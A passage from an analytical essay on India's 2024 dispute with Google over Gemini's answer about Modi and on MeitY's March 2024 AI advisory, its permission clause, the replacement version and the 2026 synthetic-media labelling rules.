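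Chandrasekhar's reading was at least arguable in February 2024, since most of this came later. But his claims about Bard were already in tension. Rule 3(1)(b) binds Google only if Google is an intermediary when it runs a chatbot, and if it is not, it has neither safe harbour nor duties under that rule. He was probably right on either view that safe harbour would not protect Google, because the chatbot's words were Google's own. That claim alone would have been fairly easy to defend, but he would then have needed to identify another law that Google had broken.

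### Bias is not on the list

Three weeks before the Gemini post, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits "eleven types of content". Even if the rule did apply, political bias is not among them. The nearest entries cover gender-based insults and racially or ethnically objectionable material, and neither fits a remark about a politician's policies. The phrase "safety and trust obligations" in Chandrasekhar's post about Bard is his own description of the rule, in language he had used in speeches since 2021.

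The entry on misinformation looks more promising, but it applies only when someone communicates the falsehood "knowingly and intentionally". Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, pointed out on the day of the post that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times. This makes it difficult to show that Google intended one particular answer. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Reuters Institute that the rules did not define misinformation or explain how to establish intent, and that the word generally implies a lack of intent.

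The Reuters Institute thought the minister meant another part of that entry, which covers claims about government business that an official fact-check unit identifies as false. But the government did not designate such a unit until 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

The ministry's own drafting also counts against him. Its advisory to platforms on 1 March, a week after the Gemini post, dealt with Rule 3(1)(b) content and "bias or discrimination" in separate paragraphs, which suggests that its officials did not think the rule already covered bias.

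### The unnamed crimes

The remaining entry, the last on the list, covers content that violates any law in force. This would include content that violates the "several provisions of the Criminal code", which Chandrasekhar did not name. The colonial-era Indian Penal Code still applied in February 2024, and three of its offences are worth considering.

The government had mentioned section 469, which punishes forgery intended to harm someone's reputation, in its answer to the Rajya Sabha. This suits a deepfake, where the forger wants people to think that the victim really spoke, but not Gemini's answer, which nobody thought came from anyone else. A prosecutor might try to apply section 153A, which punishes promoting enmity between religious and other groups, to the line about violence against minorities. But Indian courts generally require an intention to stir up enmity, which would be about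 as hard to prove against Google as intentional misinformation.

Defamation, under section 499, fits better. It protects associations as well as individuals, so the BJP could complain, and the speaker need only have had "reason to believe" the statement would damage a reputation. The strongest complaint would be about the claim that the party uses violence against religious minorities, which Gemini presented without attribution. A complaint about the word "fascist" would be weaker, since the law exempts opinions given in good faith about the public conduct of public servants. But a court would first have to decide whether a company "makes" a statement that its model composed, and Google could argue that the statement was true and in the public interest.

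### Unequal treatment and political opinion

The best case for Chandrasekhar starts with the fact that Google built Gemini, offered it to the public and chose its filters. It does not depend on Rule 3(1)(b). The software developer Paul Paras objected that a model trained on public text will link Modi with fascism if many articles do. That may explain the answer on Modi, but it doesn't explain why Gemini declined to discuss Trump. If Google could make Gemini cautious about American politicians, it is fair to ask why it didn't take the same care over Indian ones. Chandrasekhar was also right that a general warning of unreliability does not exempt a company from the law.

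Others shared his complaint. Mukherji reported in *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India* that an academic wanted "heavy intervention" from the government. In the United States, the Montana Department of Justice also accused Gemini of political bias, but relied on consumer law. It argued that Google's stated goal of providing "high-quality and accurate information" could be deceptive, and that Gemini's disclaimers warned users about errors but not about a political slant. Consumer law seems a better legal basis, because the case depends on what the company promised its customers and doesn't require officials to decide which opinions about a politician are lawful.

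Chandrasekhar's critics objected to that kind of decision. By his own test, the state should regulate AI where it harms users, but the person who questioned Gemini had only received an answer. If the answer harmed anyone, it harmed the prime minister and Chandrasekhar's own party, the BJP. The lawyer Apar Gupta, quoted in The Wire, asked whether a minister should hold powers over online content at all, or whether an autonomous body outside the ministry should exercise them. The approaching general election made the conflict of interest worse. Chandrasekhar was a BJP candidate by early March, and voting began on 19 April, eight weeks after the post about Gemini.

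The critics have the stronger legal argument, since Chandrasekhar identified neither an entry on the list nor a crime that clearly fitted. But he did not need to win that argument to influence platforms. Waghre warned that such broad rules lead to "selective enforcement", and thought public rebukes like the one to Google might serve to remind platforms of their obligations. A few weeks after the exchange, Google announced that it was restricting the election-related questions Gemini would answer, in India and elsewhere, "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic". Indian users who asked about their politicians could now expect the kind of reply Gemini had given about Trump.

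## The March 2024 advisory and his defence of it

On Friday 1 March 2024, a week after Chandrasekhar's post about Gemini, MeitY sent a two-page advisory to Google, OpenAI and other companies. It told them to get the government's permission before offering certain AI models to Indian users. Chandrasekhar defended it in interviews and two posts on X. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that required no permission.

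### The deepfake advisory of December 2023

The ministry presented the notice as a continuation of an advisory of 26 December 2023. The December advisory followed a month of talks about deepfakes between Chandrasekhar and the platforms, according to the government press release in CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*. It told intermediaries to explain clearly to users what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, let users report violations inside their apps, obey the Grievance Appellate Committee's orders on time, and refuse advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. Intermediaries that did not comply would lose safe harbour, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024).

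Most of this repeated duties that platforms already had. The press release, which Vikaspedia (2023) also carries, describes the entries in Rule 3(1)(b) as "11 listed user harms". That label isn't in the rule, but it helps explain how Chandrasekhar could see enforcing the rule as applying his harm test.

### The text of 1 March

The new advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), went well beyond existing law. Under its first clause, companies are to ensure that AI on their services "does not permit its users" to share anything on the Rule 3(1)(b) list or otherwise break the IT Act. The rule requires only reasonable efforts. A company whose image generator let through one forged picture in a million might have complied with the rule but not with the advisory.

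The second clause is just as absolute, barring companies from permitting "any bias or discrimination" or any threat to "the integrity of the electoral process". Voting in the general election was to begin seven weeks after the advisory. The IT Rules do not mention bias. Prateek Waghre said in Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* that the ministry could amend them to prohibit it, but asked, "how would detection work?"

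The third clause caused the uproar. It let companies offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". They also had to label the output as possibly wrong, and could choose to warn users with a "consent popup". Because the clause covered software and algorithms as well as AI, a literal reading would have required a shopping site to get permission to try out a new way to rank shoes. The ministry did not say which office would decide, what evidence it would require or how long a decision would take.

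The fourth clause required companies to tell users that sharing unlawful material could lead to removal of the post, suspension of the account and punishment under the law.

A separate paragraph on synthetic media says that if a company's software can create or alter text, sound, images or video that someone might use as misinformation or a deepfake, the company should label the result or embed a permanent identifier in it. The identifier should make it possible to tell that the content came from the company's software, or to trace the user and the "first originator". Under the IT Rules, the government could previously require only large social media platforms to identify the first originator of a message, according to the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. The paragraph is very broad, since someone could use almost any edited photograph to mislead. It is hard to see how a permanent identifier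 would work for text, which anyone can retype.

The ministry ended the advisory by telling companies to comply immediately and to report within 15 days, by 16 March, on what they had done. It also warned of prosecution for breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules, but attached no penalty to ignoring the advisory itself. The warning therefore did not cover a company that launched a model without permission but broke no other law, although few companies would have wanted to test this.

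### Who needed permission

The reaction over the weekend was hostile. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the law blog IPRMENTLAW. The American investor Martin Casado called it "a travesty", according to TechCrunch's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. Startups complained that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approval process.

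On Monday 4 March, Chandrasekhar replied on X that the advisory was "aimed at the Significant platforms" and that the need for permission "will not apply to startups" (The Wire, 2024). This answered the startups' main complaint, but only on X. MeitY had addressed the advisory itself to "all intermediaries / platforms" and made no exception for small ones.

He also left "significant" undefined. The IT Rules have a category of "significant social media intermediary", based on the number of users, and Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, assumed that he meant this but could not be sure. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that Pratik Desai, founder of the farming platform Kissan AI, welcomed the exemption as "a good start" and asked for revenue and user numbers that would define a startup.

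Vaishnaw described a different scope, telling a press conference that the advisory would apply to social media platforms and not to platforms in healthcare or agriculture. ChatGPT is not a social network, so by his account the advisory presumably did not cover OpenAI, although Swarajya reported that the ministry had sent the company the notice. Companies now had three versions of who needed permission, and the broadest was the only formal one.

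Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told NDTV Profit that lawyers had become used to advising clients on advisories as well as laws, but that he could not rely on posts on X. He wanted the ministry to write the exemption into the advisory. He also said that many Indian startups build their products on large companies' models. If those companies withdrew their models from India while they waited for permission, the exemption would be of little use to the startups.

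An exemption based on size also fits badly with a test based on harm. In late February the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola opened an Indian chatbot, Krutrim, to the public. Its answers were full of errors and made-up claims, but it attracted much less attention than Gemini, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024). It is unclear whether Krutrim would have counted as a startup or a large platform, but the harm to a user it misled would be the same either way. The best argument for the exemption is that a large platform's mistakes reach more people, but Chandrasekhar doesn't appear to have made it.

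### Which models counted as untested

Chandrasekhar said the advisory concerned "untested" AI platforms, and in his second post he called them "lab level /undertested". The advisory's own word, "under-testing", most naturally describes a model that its developer is still testing. More importantly, he left out the other half of the phrase, "unreliable". A chatbot that still invents facts after months of testing would need permission under the advisory but not under his account of it.

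Matthan doubted that anyone could draw this line for a language model. A language model gives the answer it calculates to be most probable, so it will sometimes be wrong however good its makers are. He argued that a system anyone could test completely would not be general-purpose. The ministry itself required labels about the "inherent fallibility" of a model's output, which supports him because it implies that every model is unreliable to some degree.

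Matthan thought that the government could insist on rigorous tests before release, but he opposed official approval. He argued that an official who approved a model that later produced gibberish would lose his post, so no official would approve one. He preferred to have companies correct faults quickly after release, and gave the example of Google pausing Gemini's image generation after complaints. This would work for embarrassing pictures, but is less reassuring for a deepfake released two days before an election, when a correction may come too late.

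Chandrasekhar thought companies should find the faults in their models before the public does. He said that nobody should confuse the public internet with a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, according to The Decoder's *India tightens regulation of AI models from major tech platforms*. This is reasonable, and Vaishnaw similarly summed up the advisory as advice to "test your model before launching". But the advisory set no tests, while a rule requiring testing would have specified who must test what.

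### Permission as insurance

Chandrasekhar's most original argument was that permission, labels and consent were an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". In his second post he added that platforms faced criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour if undertested AI caused harm or enabled unlawful content. He suggested they could protect themselves by asking the government for permission first. He blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who, he said, should know better.

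Nothing in the advisory makes permission a defence in court, and permission is not among the conditions for safe harbour in section 79. If a chatbot told a user to take ten times the right dose of a medicine and the user sued, a company with permission could show that the government had agreed to the launch, which might be some evidence of care. But a ministry cannot cancel a consumer's right to sue by sending the company a letter. Sinha asked which legal provision would allow the government to offer such protection, and Chandrasekhar does not seem to have named one.

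Sinha also asked why, if permission was insurance, the government was denying it to startups. It is hard to find a good answer, because exempting startups makes sense if permission was a burden, but then the insurance argument fails.

Labels and consent could more plausibly protect a company, because a user who has accepted a clear warning will find it harder to claim that the company misled him. They would not help against a claim by someone the chatbot defamed to another user, because that person never accepted the warning. Chandrasekhar had also told Google nine days earlier that such a warning did not exempt it from the law.

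### Voluntary advice and future law

Both ministers said that the advisory was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance, according to JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). Vaishnaw added that it was not a "regulatory framework". Their description fits the legal status of advisories at the time, but not the tone of the document, in which the ministry told companies what they "must" do "with immediate effect". If compliance was voluntary, startups also had little need for their exemption.

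Chandrasekhar wanted companies to treat the advisory as more than a suggestion. TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* quotes him as saying that the government was "signalling that this is the future of regulation" and "We are doing it as an advisory today asking you to comply". He also linked the advisory to planned legislation on generative AI and to the election, in which he expected people to use misinformation and deepfakes. The fear about the election is a reason to label deepfakes, but a much weaker reason to require permission for every unreliable algorithm.

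Lawyers disagreed about how much the advisory's lack of formal status mattered. JSA questioned whether the IT Rules allowed the ministry to issue advisories on AI governance at all, and Sinha found no legal power to demand approval. Matthan thought that the advisory followed logically from the IT Rules and that a court would not disregard it merely because it was not a formal regulation. He said none of his clients would have the courage to wait for proper rules before complying. He probably overstated the advisory's legal basis, since no existing rule mentions permission, but his account of how companies behave is convincing.

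In practice, a cautious company would have kept a new model off the Indian market until an official approved it, even if the model had harmed no one. This is hard to reconcile with Chandrasekhar's 2023 promise not to ban anything without a link to user harm.

### The replacement of 15 March

The ministry withdrew the advisory one day before the first status reports were due and issued a second version. The law firm Saraf and Partners noted that the second version widened the range of unlawful content.

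| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label; pop-up optional | No permission; a label, and a consent pop-up or something equivalent |
| Status report | Within 15 days | None |
| Unlawful content | Anything that Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act prohibits | Also content that other laws prohibit |
| Bias and threats to elections | Companies must not permit them | Kept |
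| Synthetic media | A label or an identifier that can lead to the software, the user or the first originator | Kept, with identifiers that also show who altered the content |
| Warning of prosecution | For breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules | Kept |

The ministry dropped the permission requirement, which Chandrasekhar had spent two weeks defending, and kept nearly everything else. The bias clause remained without a definition, and Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan noted that companies still had no guidance on what would threaten an election.

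The ministry sent the new version to eight large intermediaries "for now", according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, lists them as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (with YouTube), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and the Indian company ShareChat. So the second advisory went to large platforms, as Chandrasekhar had said of the first. OpenAI was not on the list, although its chatbot was the best known.

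### Agility or another agency's idea

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as evidence of the "nimbleness and agility" of India's approach to AI. He thought the government wanted to leave companies free to innovate and to act when problems arose, with the "hammer" close at hand. This is partly right, since few governments withdraw a measure within two weeks, and a statute with the same permission clause would have taken far longer to repeal. But the ministry could change course so quickly partly because it had written the clause without settling who it covered or how it would work, which Nachiappan also criticised. A short consultation with the companies would probably have exposed these faults before 1 March.

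An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu a different explanation, that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was "not the brainchild of MeitY". They identify neither the official nor the agency. The claim fits the disagreement they found within the government, in which MeitY favoured light regulation. It would also explain why the two ministers described the advisory's scope so differently, since they may have been defending a text they had not written.

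However, by the time of the interviews the advisory was an embarrassment, and people in the ministry had a reason to disown it. It came from MeitY's cyber law group, which had also issued the December advisory. The March advisory's concern with bias and unreliable models closely matches what Chandrasekhar had been saying about Google. Another agency may have pressed for the permission clause while MeitY supplied the rest, but there is no public evidence of this. Whoever had the idea, Chandrasekhar publicly defended it as his government's future policy and chose to call it an insurance policy.

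### Labels become law

Mohanty and Sahu found that the replacement advisory was still in force in November 2024. On 10 February 2026 MeitY made labelling law by amending the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information", and gave platforms ten days to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). LiveLaw (2026) reported that the ministry used its rule-making power under section 87 of the IT Act, so these duties are binding in a way the advisories' duties were not.

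The 2026 rules are also more precise. They apply to realistic sound, images and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They exclude routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and training materials. A photographer who brightens a wedding picture therefore doesn't have to label it, whereas the 2024 wording could have covered the picture if someone might misuse it. The law firm Freshfields points out that the definition excludes AI-generated text. Gemini's answer about Modi, which helped to provoke the first advisory, would therefore need no label.

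Platforms must put a noticeable label on synthetic images and video and an audible notice, spoken or otherwise, before synthetic audio. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata, which can identify the tool that made the content, and stop users from removing it (SCC Online, 2026). The advisories had also sought identifiers that could be used to trace the user. A draft had required labels to cover 10 per cent of an image, but the ministry settled for "prominent" ones (Singh, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, 2026). A platform that ignores these duties can lose safe harbour.

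On 6 August 2026 Jitin Prasada, Chandrasekhar's successor, told the Lok Sabha that the labels and traceable metadata were meant to help users recognise synthetic material, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The government still issues advisories on such material. In October MeitY called for labels and context in an advisory on misleading content during protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). In early November another advisory asked streaming services and news sites to take more care with AI-generated content and covered eight other matters, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

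Neither the ministry nor Chandrasekhar ever gave a legal basis for the permission clause in the March 2024 advisory. A draft rule from March 2026 would require each advisory to state its legal basis.
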